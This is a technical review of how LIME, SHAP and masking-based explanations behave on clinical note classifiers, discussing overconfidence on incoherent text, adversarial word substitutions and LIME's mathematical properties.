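In other studies, masking words changed the output of clinical classifiers a good deal, so these models did not stay confident regardless of what was removed. Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Extend and Explain*, explained a model that assigns diagnosis codes to MIMIC discharge summaries. Their method divides a summary into blocks of ten tokens and repeatedly masks each block with a probability of 0.1, until each has been masked about 100 times. A block's score is the difference in average output between the copies that mask it and those that keep it. Masking a block that contained "nstemi", an abbreviation for a type of heart attack, lowered the probability of the matching code by 0.42.

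Two clinicians then judged blocks without knowing which method had selected them. Of 400 blocks from the masking method, they found 72 and 75 informative for the diagnosis, compared with 41 and 45 from a rival method and 7 and 10 from random selection. The rival method replaces the words around a masked block with suggestions from a language model, which should make its altered notes read more naturally, but the clinicians found fewer of its blocks informative. This comparison measures plausibility, though, and each clinician judged more than 80% of the masking method's top blocks uninformative.

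These notes are altered much less than LIME's. On average they are missing a tenth of their text, in runs of ten tokens. The model had also seen mask tokens in its first stage of training, which hid 15 percent of the tokens. Stremmel and colleagues chose one tenth after a single clinician compared several settings, although masking half of each note would have taken about a fifth of the time.

Cho and colleagues used SHAP to explain a model and then to change it. Their classifier used notes written on the day of spinal surgery to predict whether a patient would go home the next day. SHAP gave high scores to words such as "discharge" and "dc", which can record a decision already made. The team masked high-scoring words that also appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms, retrained the model on the masked notes, and tested both the original and retrained models on unaltered notes.

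The retrained model correctly identified 57 percent of the next-day discharges, down from 68 percent. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random next-day discharge above a random longer stay, fell from 0.88 to 0.85. But its probabilities were closer to the outcomes. Its Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, fell from 0.093 to 0.071. SHAP therefore seems to have identified words that mattered to the model, even though it works from altered notes.

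That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prepared list had already narrowed the choice to discharge terms. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not mask random words for comparison, so the improvement may have come from masking in general. They also acknowledge that a model may learn to use artefacts from the mask symbols as signals.

Masking had a larger effect in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), which combined notes with other hospital data. When discharge-related terms were masked, three of the four classifiers tested predicted the majority class for every patient, and the fourth found very few next-day discharges. At least one of the three still ranked patients usefully. A count of predictions above a fixed threshold, like the 86 copies above 0.75, can therefore drop sharply even when much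 of the ranking is preserved. As in the spinal surgery study, the masks both removed information and added an unusual symbol, and the results do not separate the two effects.

### Fluent notes with different explanations

Edits that keep the text fluent and the predicted classes unchanged can also change the explanations, as Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) showed in *DARE*. One of their datasets consisted of MIMIC discharge summaries, to which a model assigned diagnosis codes from among the 50 most frequent.

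Their procedure first finds the words whose replacement is likely to change the attributions most. For each word, a language model trained on clinical text suggests three substitutes, and the procedure keeps the one that changes the attributions most without changing the set of predicted codes. It replaces at most 0.5 percent of the words, or about a dozen in an average summary of 2,500 words.

Ivankay and colleagues compared the attributions before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They tested attention weights and three methods based on the network's internals. Saliency uses the gradient at the original note, integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the note, and DeepLIFT traces differences from a reference input back through the network. They repeated the test on a model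 trained on deliberately misleading word substitutions.

| Attribution method | Similarity, ordinary model | Similarity, model trained on substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Saliency | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For two of the four methods, the explanation after a dozen substitutions bore almost no resemblance to the original, and the extra training barely helped. Explanations can therefore be unstable even when the altered note is fluent.

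The substitutions in these results were chosen to do damage, so the results are little guide to the effect of ordinary rewording. Ivankay and colleagues also did not test LIME or SHAP. Some substitutions change the medical content, which may justify part of the change in the explanation. In a drug review from another of their datasets, "sexual dysfunction" became "nerve dysfunction", yet the software that measures similarity of meaning still gave the pair 0.93.

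### Posts about depression

Research on social media posts fills some of the gaps, though posts are much shorter than discharge summaries and lack their structure. In *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026), removing words from posts lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier for depression by 0.5 percentage points on one test set and 1.3 on another. Shuffling sentences affected some models but not others. On general language tasks, *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) found that 75 to 90 percent of BERT classifiers' correct predictions stay the same when the words are randomly shuffled. These figures reflect only the predicted class, so the models' confidence may have changed more.

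Islam, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection*, measured run-to-run stability, which the kidney-stone study did not test. They ran LIME five times on each post and compared the ten top-ranked words. The average overlap between two runs was 0.66 for emotions and 0.68 for severity, which corresponds to about eight shared words out of ten. The rankings agreed less well, and roughly one pair of words in five changed order between runs. Explanations of discharge summaries are probably less stable if LIME uses the same number of copies, because it has far more words to score.

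Islam and colleagues also varied how they removed words in their deletion test. For emotions, the model's score fell by an average of 0.28 when they deleted the ten top-ranked words, 0.25 when they masked them and 0.23 when they replaced them with a token for unknown words. The same explanations of the same classifier therefore looked about a fifth more faithful under deletion than under the unknown-word token.

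## Why does a classifier stay confident when a note no longer makes sense?

The kidney-stone classifier gave 86 of 500 altered copies of one note a probability above 0.75, but we can't tell why from the count alone. The words that mattered may have survived the alterations, or the classifier may be confident on broken text because nothing in its training lowered its confidence on such text. When very little text is left, it may also return much the same default answer whatever words remain. The cause matters for LIME and SHAP because we can learn something about how the model treats real notes from a prediction based on surviving evidence, but almost nothing about the words in this note from a default answer.

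### The evidence can survive the damage

Suppose a length-of-stay model counts words and ignores their order. It adds each word's weight to a constant, the intercept. The total is the log-odds of a long stay, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a total of 0 means a probability of 0.50 and a total of 2 means 0.88. The weights here are invented, and every word not listed has a weight of zero.

| Term | Weight (log-odds) |
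|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.5 |
| stent | +1.0 |
| sepsis | +0.8 |
| antibiotics | +0.6 |
| fever | +0.5 |
| stable | −0.4 |

The invented note contains all five words, so its total is 2.0 and its probability is 0.88. The fragment "sepsis stent antibiotics" has a total of 1.9 and a probability of 0.87. Removing 18 of the 21 words barely changes the prediction, and the classifier is working as designed. Sixteen of the missing words had no weight, and the other two, "fever" and "stable", nearly cancel out.

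LIME would produce many such fragments. Under its default sampling, about 37 percent of the altered copies of this note would score above 0.75, more than twice the share in the kidney-stone experiment. Even "sepsis stent" scores 0.79. The model scores these fragments by the same rule it applies to complete notes.

For a model like this, word scores on the log-odds scale are exact even when the copies are incoherent. Removing "stent" lowers the total by 1.0 whatever other words are present, so its Shapley value is 1.0, and a linear surrogate fitted to the log-odds recovers the same number apart from slight shrinkage caused by LIME's penalty. On the probability scale, the effect varies: "stent" adds 0.15 when it completes the note and 0.24 when it is the only word. LIME fits probabilities by default, so its coefficient mixes such values. The curve that converts log-odds into probabilities causes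 this mixing, which would occur even if every copy were a well-written note.

The model is still poor, because it adds 0.8 for "sepsis" although the doctor wrote "No sepsis", and deleting "No" does not change its output. An explanation that gives "sepsis" a score of +0.8 is faithful to the model and would help a developer find the fault.

How far this reassurance extends to neural networks depends on how much they use word order. Many use surprisingly little on ordinary language tasks. When Pham and colleagues shuffled the words, most correct predictions stayed the same, and confidence fell by only one to three percentage points across five tasks, for example from 0.99 to 0.96 for the sentiment of film reviews. They also ran LIME before and after shuffling, and the average size of the word scores changed by only 0.008 on four of six tasks. That comparison makes the models look somewhat more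 stable than they are, because it used only examples whose predicted class stayed the same across five different shuffles.

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) trained a sentiment classifier only on shuffled sentences and tested it on intact ones. It was 92 percent accurate, compared with 94 percent for a classifier trained on normal text. They interpret this as a sign that models rely on the wrong kind of evidence, but it also undercuts their premise that shuffling leaves no information about the right answer. In a film review, "thrilling" is good evidence of a positive opinion wherever it appears. Shared words are much weaker evidence that one sentence follows from another.

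Clinical text probably lies somewhere in between. A word such as "stent" is informative almost anywhere in a note, while "denies" means little without the symptom it negates. Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai (2019), in *Improved hierarchical patient classification with language model pretraining over clinical notes*, found that a network that reads MIMIC notes in order predicted discharge diagnoses better than models that treat a note as an unordered collection of terms. Their network was also pretrained, so word order may not account for all of the gain. Still, the result suggests that a good clinical classifier makes some use of word order and therefore loses information when LIME disrupts it.

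Pretraining may also help a network repair some of the damage. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), the language model BERT almost always chose correctly between words such as "from" and "form" using only the rest of the sentence. Similarly, "obstructing kidney ▢" still suggests "stone", but the words around a masked "No" may not be enough to recover it.

### Training does not reward doubt about nonsense

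Surviving evidence cannot account for every confident prediction. A two-class neural classifier computes two numbers, z₁ for a long stay and z₂ for a short one, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(long stay) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

The function gives each class a probability of 0.50 when the network produces two equal numbers, but it has no output that means "this is not a note". A fragment therefore gets an uncertain prediction only if the network produces two nearly equal numbers for it.

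Standard training does not teach a classifier to be less confident when a note stops making sense. It uses real notes with known outcomes and adjusts the network to raise the probability of the outcome that occurred. This penalises confident errors on real notes, but not a confident answer to "shows kidney", because the training set contains no such text. The network's prediction for that text is a by-product of what it learned from real notes.

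Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that a model can stay confident even when its input has been cut down to nonsense. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that seems to matter least to the model's confidence, for as long as the model's answer stays the same. One example comes from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short paragraphs. The paragraph described how Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's investment to fund his experiments in Colorado Springs, and the question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

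The procedure shortened SQuAD questions to an average of 2.27 words. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers questions that the model had answered correctly. The workers scored 80.58 out of 100 on the originals and 31.72 on the shortened versions, while the model gave the same answers to both because the procedure was designed to preserve them.

The paragraph stayed intact, though, so the model could still find a likely answer there with little of the question left. Another of their examples shows how hard it is to separate the causes. The question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" comes with a paragraph about two football teams. Without the word "Broncos", a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stayed near 0.90. The model may have been matching "practice", which was still in the question, to "practiced", which the paragraph uses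 only for the Broncos. Feng and colleagues report similar results on sentiment analysis and quiz questions, where there is no second text to help.

Input reduction searches for nonsensical inputs that the model still classifies confidently. At each step it makes the deletion expected to affect the model least, and it stops before the prediction changes. LIME deletes words at random, so the input reduction experiment shows that such inputs exist close to ordinary ones, but not how often LIME would generate them.

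The best evidence that training makes classifiers confident on inputs that no longer make sense comes from an experiment by Feng and colleagues. They continued to train the same networks on normal examples, but added a term that rewarded an even spread of probability on reduced inputs. Input reduction then stopped earlier, at 4.97 words on average for SQuAD, and accuracy on normal questions rose slightly, from 77.41 to 78.03 percent. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", at a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths did not have this effect. Stopping the original training early did not either, which is evidence against the explanation that the networks had trained for too long.

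The models in that study predate BERT. Gupta and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, using nine ways of corrupting a text. One deletes the half of the words that matter least to the model. It turned a negative film review into "a–n won do to franchise", which the classifier still labelled negative with 99.96 percent confidence. As with input reduction, keeping the words that matter most to the model favours the original answer.

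Their overall figures are more informative, because some of the nine methods change the answer quite often. On a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, 28 percent of the predictions on ruined text no longer matched the expected label, but average confidence was still 94.6 percent. The model's confidence in those 28 percent must therefore have averaged at least about 81 percent, even if it was 100 percent confident in all the others. Evidence for the original answer cannot explain such confidence in a different answer. Crowd workers who tried the same kind of task on ruined text were right 35 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

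Models learn to notice broken text when the task requires it. When Pham and colleagues tested classifiers trained to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the classifiers labelled most shuffled sentences unacceptable, with an average confidence of 0.95. Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" class to their classifiers and trained them on ruined examples, after which the classifiers recognised between 95 and almost 100 percent of such text, depending on the dataset. A length-of-stay classifier has had no such training, and recalibrating its probabilities on real notes doesn't provide it, because recalibration only adjusts confidence where outcomes are known.

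### Does distance from real notes itself raise confidence?

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) seems to offer a deeper, mathematical reason. It studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs are a linear function of the input plus a constant, written Vx + a.

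Their theorem assumes that no region's matrix V has two identical rows, which they consider a very mild condition. Then for almost any input x and any margin ε, however small, there is a number α such that the network gives some class a probability of at least 1 − ε on the input αx. As α grows without limit, that probability tends to 1.

Multiplying an input by an ever larger number α moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are finite in number and have flat sides, the line eventually enters one of them and never leaves. From there on, the outputs for the classes grow at different constant rates, so the gap between the largest and the rest keeps widening. If two outputs are 0.2α and 0.1α, the probability of the leading class rises from 0.52 at α = 1 to 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99 at α = 50, even though the input has become no more informative.

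This theorem does not directly apply to altered notes, although they are also far from the training data in some sense, because deleting words does not multiply an input by a growing number. A note has a finite number of altered versions, all made from the same word representations or a mask, so they cannot be arbitrarily far away. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem needs an unbounded space of inputs and does not directly apply even to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

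If the word-count model multiplies each weight by the number of times the word occurs, including the invented note twice raises the total from 2.0 to 4.5 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.99. Copying text repeatedly is the kind of change the theorem describes. Deleting words instead moves the input towards an empty note, for which this model returns only its intercept.

The theorem also does not apply directly to modern text classifiers such as BERT and its relatives, because they use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard range. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that this keeps the final outputs bounded, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1 as the theorem describes. These classifiers can still be very confident, since a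 gap of 5 between two outputs already gives a probability of 0.99.

So the theorem cannot explain the 86 confident copies, but it does show that one family of networks can be highly confident about inputs far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also prove that another design, the radial basis function network, gives every class nearly the same probability far from its training examples, so not every network is confident about unfamiliar inputs.

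### What the model returns when almost nothing is left

Every classifier returns a prediction for an empty note. For the word-count model, this default is the intercept of −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38. As LIME or SHAP removes more words, predictions move towards the default, which can have several sources.

A classifier's confidence on an empty note may simply reflect how common each outcome is. If 10 percent of patients die in hospital, 0.10 is the right probability of death for a patient about whom nothing is known. That is also a 90 percent probability of survival, which can look like high confidence. But the kidney-stone classifier's two classes were about equal in size, so a sensible default is near 0.50, and class balance does not explain scores above 0.75.

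A classifier can also treat the length of a note as evidence. If it has learned to associate short text with short stays, every deletion adds false evidence for a short stay, unless a mask keeps the length constant. In the kidney-stone experiment, this association would have lowered the fragments' scores for a long stay, so it is unlikely to explain the 86 high scores.

A classifier's default answer can also be arbitrary. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate this with a thought experiment about a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain its prediction for "excellent", an explainer replaces the word with a mask token and compares the two outputs. The mask never appeared in the sentiment training data, so the classifier could not have learned from that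 data how to respond to it. Its response depends largely on the model's design, the training settings and the random numbers that set its starting state. Two hospitals could therefore train the same network on the same notes, get the same accuracy, and still have different defaults. Beyond the thought experiment, the paper relies on general findings about how sensitive neural networks are to random starting states, so it does not establish how large the differences are for clinical notes.

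Masking can also push predictions towards one class even when the relevant evidence remains. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained an image classifier on brain scans and covered parts of the scans with black patches. Predictions shifted towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible, and the shift tended to be stronger when more was hidden. They also studied a Llama language model on medical exam questions, replacing words with a meaningless string similar to LIME's UNKWORDZ.

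Their measure of this bias can indicate bias in a model that has done nothing wrong, because it compares how often the model predicts each class on intact and masked inputs and ignores the probabilities. Suppose 51 percent of patients have a short stay. With every word masked, a perfect model would give each patient a 0.51 probability of a short stay and so predict a short stay for all of them, which the measure would register as a large shift. The scans with a visible tumour are stronger evidence of bias, because the model failed to use information that was still in the image.

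### Do current language models notice missing text?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether newer and larger models lower their confidence when text is missing. It comes from models that answer questions, not from classifiers given scrambled clinical notes.

Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, gave GPT-4o-mini questions from SQuAD with progressively less of each accompanying paragraph. He asked each question ten times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In a subset of 148 questions that depended strongly on the paragraph, accuracy without any of it was 0.05, while confidence was still 0.52. Part of this contrast comes from how he selected the questions, since one criterion was that accuracy collapsed without the paragraph. He also required the ten answers to agree when the whole paragraph was available, so confidence started at 1.0.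 It fell by about half, a substantial drop but much too small for answers that were nearly always wrong.

On 41 of 400 questions, the model consistently defaulted to a wrong answer. For example, without the paragraph about American football, it expanded "AFC" as the Asian Football Confederation.

In medical conversations, replies from the most capable models acknowledged missing information more often than not. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and gave the shortened conversations to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Other language models judged whether each reply acknowledged the gap or gave a confident answer. Excluding the judge from each model's own provider, the share of overconfident replies ranged from 8 percent for Claude to 33 percent for Gemini.

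On a sample of 50 replies, two independent clinicians rated 48 and 30 percent as overconfident, while the four judges rated between 16 and 34 percent that way. The test may have made the missing text easy to notice, because 24 of the 33 shortened prompts that were audited broke off in the middle of a word. LIME removes words throughout a note, so its copies have no such obvious break. Fourteen of the audited prompts could still be answered from the remaining text, so a confident reply to those was not necessarily a mistake.

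Afrasyab also removed the patient's story from 100 exam questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." The four models still chose a different option 10 to 20 percent of the time, even though a prompt had told them that such an option might be present. An ordinary clinical classifier never gets that help.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) report a far worse result in *When Confidence Fails*. In 500 medical exam questions, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 38 percent. But the question text was intact, so the information was arguably sufficient and only the right answer was missing. When Afrasyab ran a similar test with the more accurate option "None of the other answers is correct", the four models chose it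 82 to 94 percent of the time. The models and questions also differed, but Afrasyab's models still chose it 59 to 75 percent of the time on a smaller sample from the question collection used in *When Confidence Fails*. Part of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from the wording of the option.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also compared the confidence that models stated in their replies with the probability the models assigned internally to the chosen option. The researchers could not obtain this internal probability for GPT-5.

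| Model | Stated confidence, intact options | Stated confidence, right option removed | Internal probability, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Llama 3's stated confidence was 0.97, but its internal probability averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. An explainer would therefore record near-certainty if it used the stated confidence and almost complete doubt if it used the internal probabilities. For GPT-4o the two figures nearly agree, so its internal probabilities would not have shown any more doubt than its stated confidence.

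## How do predictions on incoherent notes enter the explanation?

LIME treats a confident prediction on an incoherent note the same way whether it reflects evidence left in the note or a default answer. The prediction is one of 5,000 in the fit, and its effect on the word scores depends on the classifier's predictions for the other copies.

### Each score is a weighted sum of predictions

If we ignore the small penalty on large coefficients, LIME's weighted fit has a closed-form solution, which Mardaoui and Garreau write as

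β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀW y

Here y lists the classifier's predictions. Z has one row per copy, with a 1 for each word present and a 0 for each word absent, plus a column of ones for the constant. W holds the weights. Everything to the left of y depends only on which words LIME removed, so each coefficient is a weighted sum of the predictions, and LIME could compute the multipliers before running the classifier. Mardaoui and Garreau call this property linearity. If we add two models together, their explanations also add. Shapley values have the same property.

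LIME scores are linear in the model's predictions, so we can split them into two parts that sum to the original scores. One part uses the predictions on realistic copies and replaces the rest with zeros. The other uses the predictions on unrealistic copies and replaces those on realistic copies with zeros.

LIME's scores can depend mostly on the classifier's predictions for unrealistic copies of a note. Suppose we generously count a copy of the invented note as realistic if it lacks at most two of the 20 distinct words. Imagine a classifier that returns 1 on realistic copies if "stent" is present and 0 if it is absent, but applies the same rule to "and" on all other copies. The word "and" then has no effect on anything close to the original note. But with the default settings and many copies, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives "and" a score of 0.92 and "stent" a score of 0.08. The realistic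 copies carry about a fifth of LIME's weight, but nearly all of them contain "stent", so they provide little information about what happens without it. A real classifier is unlikely to switch so abruptly, but LIME has no safeguard against one that does.

Neither part is an explanation by itself. If a classifier returns 0.9 for every copy, the realistic part gives each word about +0.06 and the unrealistic part gives it −0.06, so they cancel. It is more useful to compare the scores with those LIME would give if a better-behaved classifier had supplied the predictions on the unrealistic copies. By linearity, the scores would change by exactly what LIME would get from fitting its surrogate to the differences between the two sets of predictions. If those differences depend only on how many words are missing, every word's score shifts by the same amount, because LIME removes all words equally often.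 If they depend on particular words, the ranking of the words can change.

### A constant prediction and a length effect

A classifier that returns 0.9 for every note would fail any test that counts confident predictions on nonsense. Its explanation would still be correct, because no word affects the prediction and the explanation gives every word a coefficient of zero, with a constant of 0.9.

In practice the predictions would vary a little, say with a standard deviation of 0.02 around 0.9, for reasons unconnected to any single word. With 5,000 copies, the scores would then be around 0.001, positive or negative. LIME would still list ten words, in an order set by chance, and another run would probably list different ones. A reader could tell this list from a meaningful one by its small scores, but not from the ranking alone.

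Now suppose that the classifier responds only to length:

p(long stay) = 0.9 − 0.4 × (share of distinct words kept)

The complete note gets 0.50 and the empty note gets 0.90. This formula is a linear model of the kind LIME fits, so LIME recovers it almost exactly. Each of the 20 words, including "and", gets −0.02. The Shapley values are the same if we treat the two occurrences of "and" as one word.

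If the classifier responds to the total number of words instead, frequent words get scores further from zero, because LIME deletes all their occurrences together. In an 800-word summary with 40 occurrences of "and", the score for "and" would be −0.02, and the score for a word that occurs once would be −0.0005. This may be one reason Miok and colleagues found function words and underscores near the top of LIME's lists. These scores would be misleading if the classifier ignores the length of real notes, but faithful if it uses length there too.

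A milder length effect occurs even in simple models. Many older classifiers use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in one document and rare elsewhere. The usual version rescales each document's values so that their squares sum to one, so when LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining words rise, by about 22 percent on average in Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis. For a linear model that uses these values, LIME's scores are about 1.36 times the words' contributions in the original document. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, but the result closely matched experiments at the default bandwidth. The factor is about the same for every word, so the words keep their ranking.

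The brain-scan classifier that Sridhar and colleagues studied seems to show a length effect, a general drift towards "healthy" that would raise or lower all patches' scores together. More seriously, it sometimes missed a tumour that was still visible. The tumour then no longer had its usual effect on the prediction, so the patches showing it would lose credit relative to the others.

### Two words that always occur together

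Suppose that "ureteral" and "stent" never occur apart in a hospital's notes. Four classifiers return 1 if they predict a long stay and 0 otherwise. One checks for "ureteral", one checks for "stent", one requires both words, and one accepts either. They agree on every real note because every real note has both words or neither.

The table shows the scores for "ureteral" and "stent", in that order, in a note that contains both. Leave-one-out scores measure the drop in the prediction when we delete one word from the complete note. The LIME scores are for 20 distinct words and the default settings.

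| The classifier returns 1 if it finds | Shapley values | Leave-one-out | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ureteral" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "stent" | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| both | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | 0.65, 0.65 |
| either | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | 0.35, 0.35 |

When the classifier requires both words, the word added second raises the output from 0 to 1, and each word is added second in half of all orders. When the classifier accepts either word, the one added first raises the output, and each is added first in half of all orders. The two classifiers therefore have the same Shapley values, though they work differently. Leave-one-out distinguishes them, but it misses both words when the classifier accepts either, just as it could miss "fever" and "antibiotics" in the invented note.

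All the differences between the rows come from altered notes that contain one of the words without the other. These notes carry about 37 percent of LIME's weight, but no real note contains just one of the words. Testing the classifiers on more real notes would therefore never distinguish them, and training a network on real notes does not directly favor any of the four rules.

The scores would agree if the explainer averaged over real notes consistent with the known words. The presence of "stent" would then imply the presence of "ureteral", so all four classifiers would get the same equal split. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes how such conditional Shapley values tend to spread credit between correlated features. Marginal Shapley values ignore the correlation and describe the model's functional form instead. *The many Shapley values for model explanation*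 (2019) stresses that the assumed distribution of the features can change attributions in kind as well as in size. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for.

Someone could also deliberately exploit the gap between real and altered inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) shows that models can be built so that their explanations hide what the models use.

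### What a confident prediction on nonsense tells us

A high probability for a nonsense note does not by itself show that an explanation is wrong. The word scores reflect how predictions differ between altered copies of the note, and whatever the predictions have in common goes into the constant term. If every fragment scores 0.9, the ranking of words is unaffected. But the explanation could be badly distorted when fragments score 0.6 with "and" and 0.4 without it, even though none of these predictions looks overconfident.

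We would need to know which words the 86 copies of the chest-pain note that scored above 0.75 kept that the other 414 lacked, and Miok and colleagues could check this from the predictions they already have. If most of the 86 contained "diabetes" and few of the others did, a high score for "diabetes" would correctly describe how the classifier responded to those copies. The 500 copies can't show whether it responds to "diabetes" the same way in real notes.

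Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, found that models often give unreliable probabilities for the altered inputs that explainers use, and they prove that this undermines the quality of explanations. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) likewise argues that poor calibration can bias the results of common methods. However, an explanation can be correct even when calibration is poor. If half of all patients stay long, the constant classifier's prediction of 0.9 for an empty note is badly calibrated, but the explanation is still correct because the classifier makes the same prediction for every copy. The experiments of Decker and colleagues also used image models and compared explanations with human perception and the actual location of objects,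 which is closer to testing plausibility than faithfulness.

### Does averaging dilute the important words?

Miok and colleagues list "dilution through averaging" as one of their six challenges. They argue that averaging over many altered copies blurs the effect of key words and produces diffuse explanations.

Averaging does not always have this effect. For a classifier that returns 1 whenever one particular word is present, Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores converge to 1 for that word and 0 for every other. The average includes thousands of copies with many words missing, but that word has the same effect in all of them. They also tested a small decision tree that returned 1 if a restaurant review contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". Those three words got high scores, and the other 32 scored near zero.

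Interactions between words reduce individual scores. If a classifier returns 1 only when four particular words are all present, deleting any one of them from the complete note lowers the output from 1 to 0. Yet in a note with 20 distinct words, LIME gives each of the four a score of only 0.32. The other 16 words get scores close to zero, so the explanation still identifies the right words.

Dilution is serious when a word affects the prediction only in a nearly complete note. Suppose a classifier returns 1 for a 20-word note if "stent" is present and at most two words are missing, and 0 otherwise. LIME then gives "stent" a score of 0.14 and each of the other 19 words a score of 0.05. If the classifier instead responds normally to "stent" until half the words are gone, "stent" gets 0.77 and the others get 0.04. How diffuse the explanation becomes therefore depends on how many words can be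 removed before the classifier stops responding normally.

Miok and colleagues have identified a real risk, but their experiments do not show that it occurred. They cite their deletion test as evidence, yet confidence fell sharply when they removed the one or two words that LIME had ranked highest. If LIME had badly blurred the difference between the key words and the rest, it would not have ranked the key words first. A better test would be to refit the surrogate using only copies of the note with few words missing, and see whether the top scores rise and the rest fall.

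One result from clinical text suggests that altered notes need not ruin an explanation. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel and colleagues compared LIME on pathology reports with a gradient method that uses only the original text, and judged that the gradient scores compared well with LIME's. They switched to the gradient method mainly because it produced 1,000 explanations in about 50 minutes instead of roughly 80 hours. Agreement between two methods does not prove that either is faithful. Their classifier was also a favourable case for LIME because it detects phrases of three to five words anywhere in the report, so removing words in one place leaves phrases elsewhere intact.

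### How much do explanations of text vary?

If each word added a fixed amount to the prediction, the surrogate would fit perfectly, and repeated runs of LIME on one note would give almost identical scores no matter how incoherent the copies were. Runs differ because the surrogate can't capture interactions between words and each run samples different copies. Instability is therefore a poor measure of how much harm unrealistic notes do. The length effect described above, for example, would give a perfectly stable explanation in which every score was an artefact.

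Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanations of three BERT-family classifiers changed when they varied only the number of copies, from 1,000 to 7,000. Average similarity to the explanations from the default 5,000 copies was 82 percent for tweets, 84 percent for short symptom descriptions and 71.5 percent for film reviews. The reviews averaged 230 words, far fewer than most discharge summaries. Some of the difference comes from the runs with very few copies, and the explanations became steadier as the number rose.

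They then built XAIFooler, a program that looks for small changes in wording that alter the explanation but not the predicted class. In one description of symptoms, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently", and "joint" (from "joint pain") fell from third place in the explanation to eleventh. On film reviews, 72 to 75 percent of the top five words stayed in the top five after such changes, compared with 82 or 83 percent when they reran LIME on the unchanged text. Deliberately searching for disruptive changes therefore added only about ten percentage points to the existing instability.

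In a follow-up, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) showed that the size of such effects also depends on how researchers compare two explanations. If an attack replaces "vomit" with "puked", a simple count of shared words treats this as one important word lost and another gained. On symptom descriptions, with 50 percent similarity as the threshold for success, that kind of measure counted 98 percent of attacks as successful, but 8 percent after an adjustment for synonyms. A measure that gives more weight to the highest-ranked words counted 20 percent before the adjustment and 12 percent after it.

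Newer models may give steadier explanations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, compared BERT and RoBERTa with four generative language models from the Qwen and Llama families. They added typing errors, deleted or shuffled words, substituted synonyms, or translated the text into German and back, then checked whether the word with the highest leave-one-out score had changed. It changed in 47 percent of cases for the two older models and 12.5 percent for the generative ones. Deleting words made the biggest difference, changing the top word in 83 percent of cases for the older models and 20 percent for the generative ones. Substituting synonyms changed it in about 3 percent of cases or fewer for both groups.

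The generative models were also at least 50 times larger, so Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effects of size and design. They acknowledge that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading.

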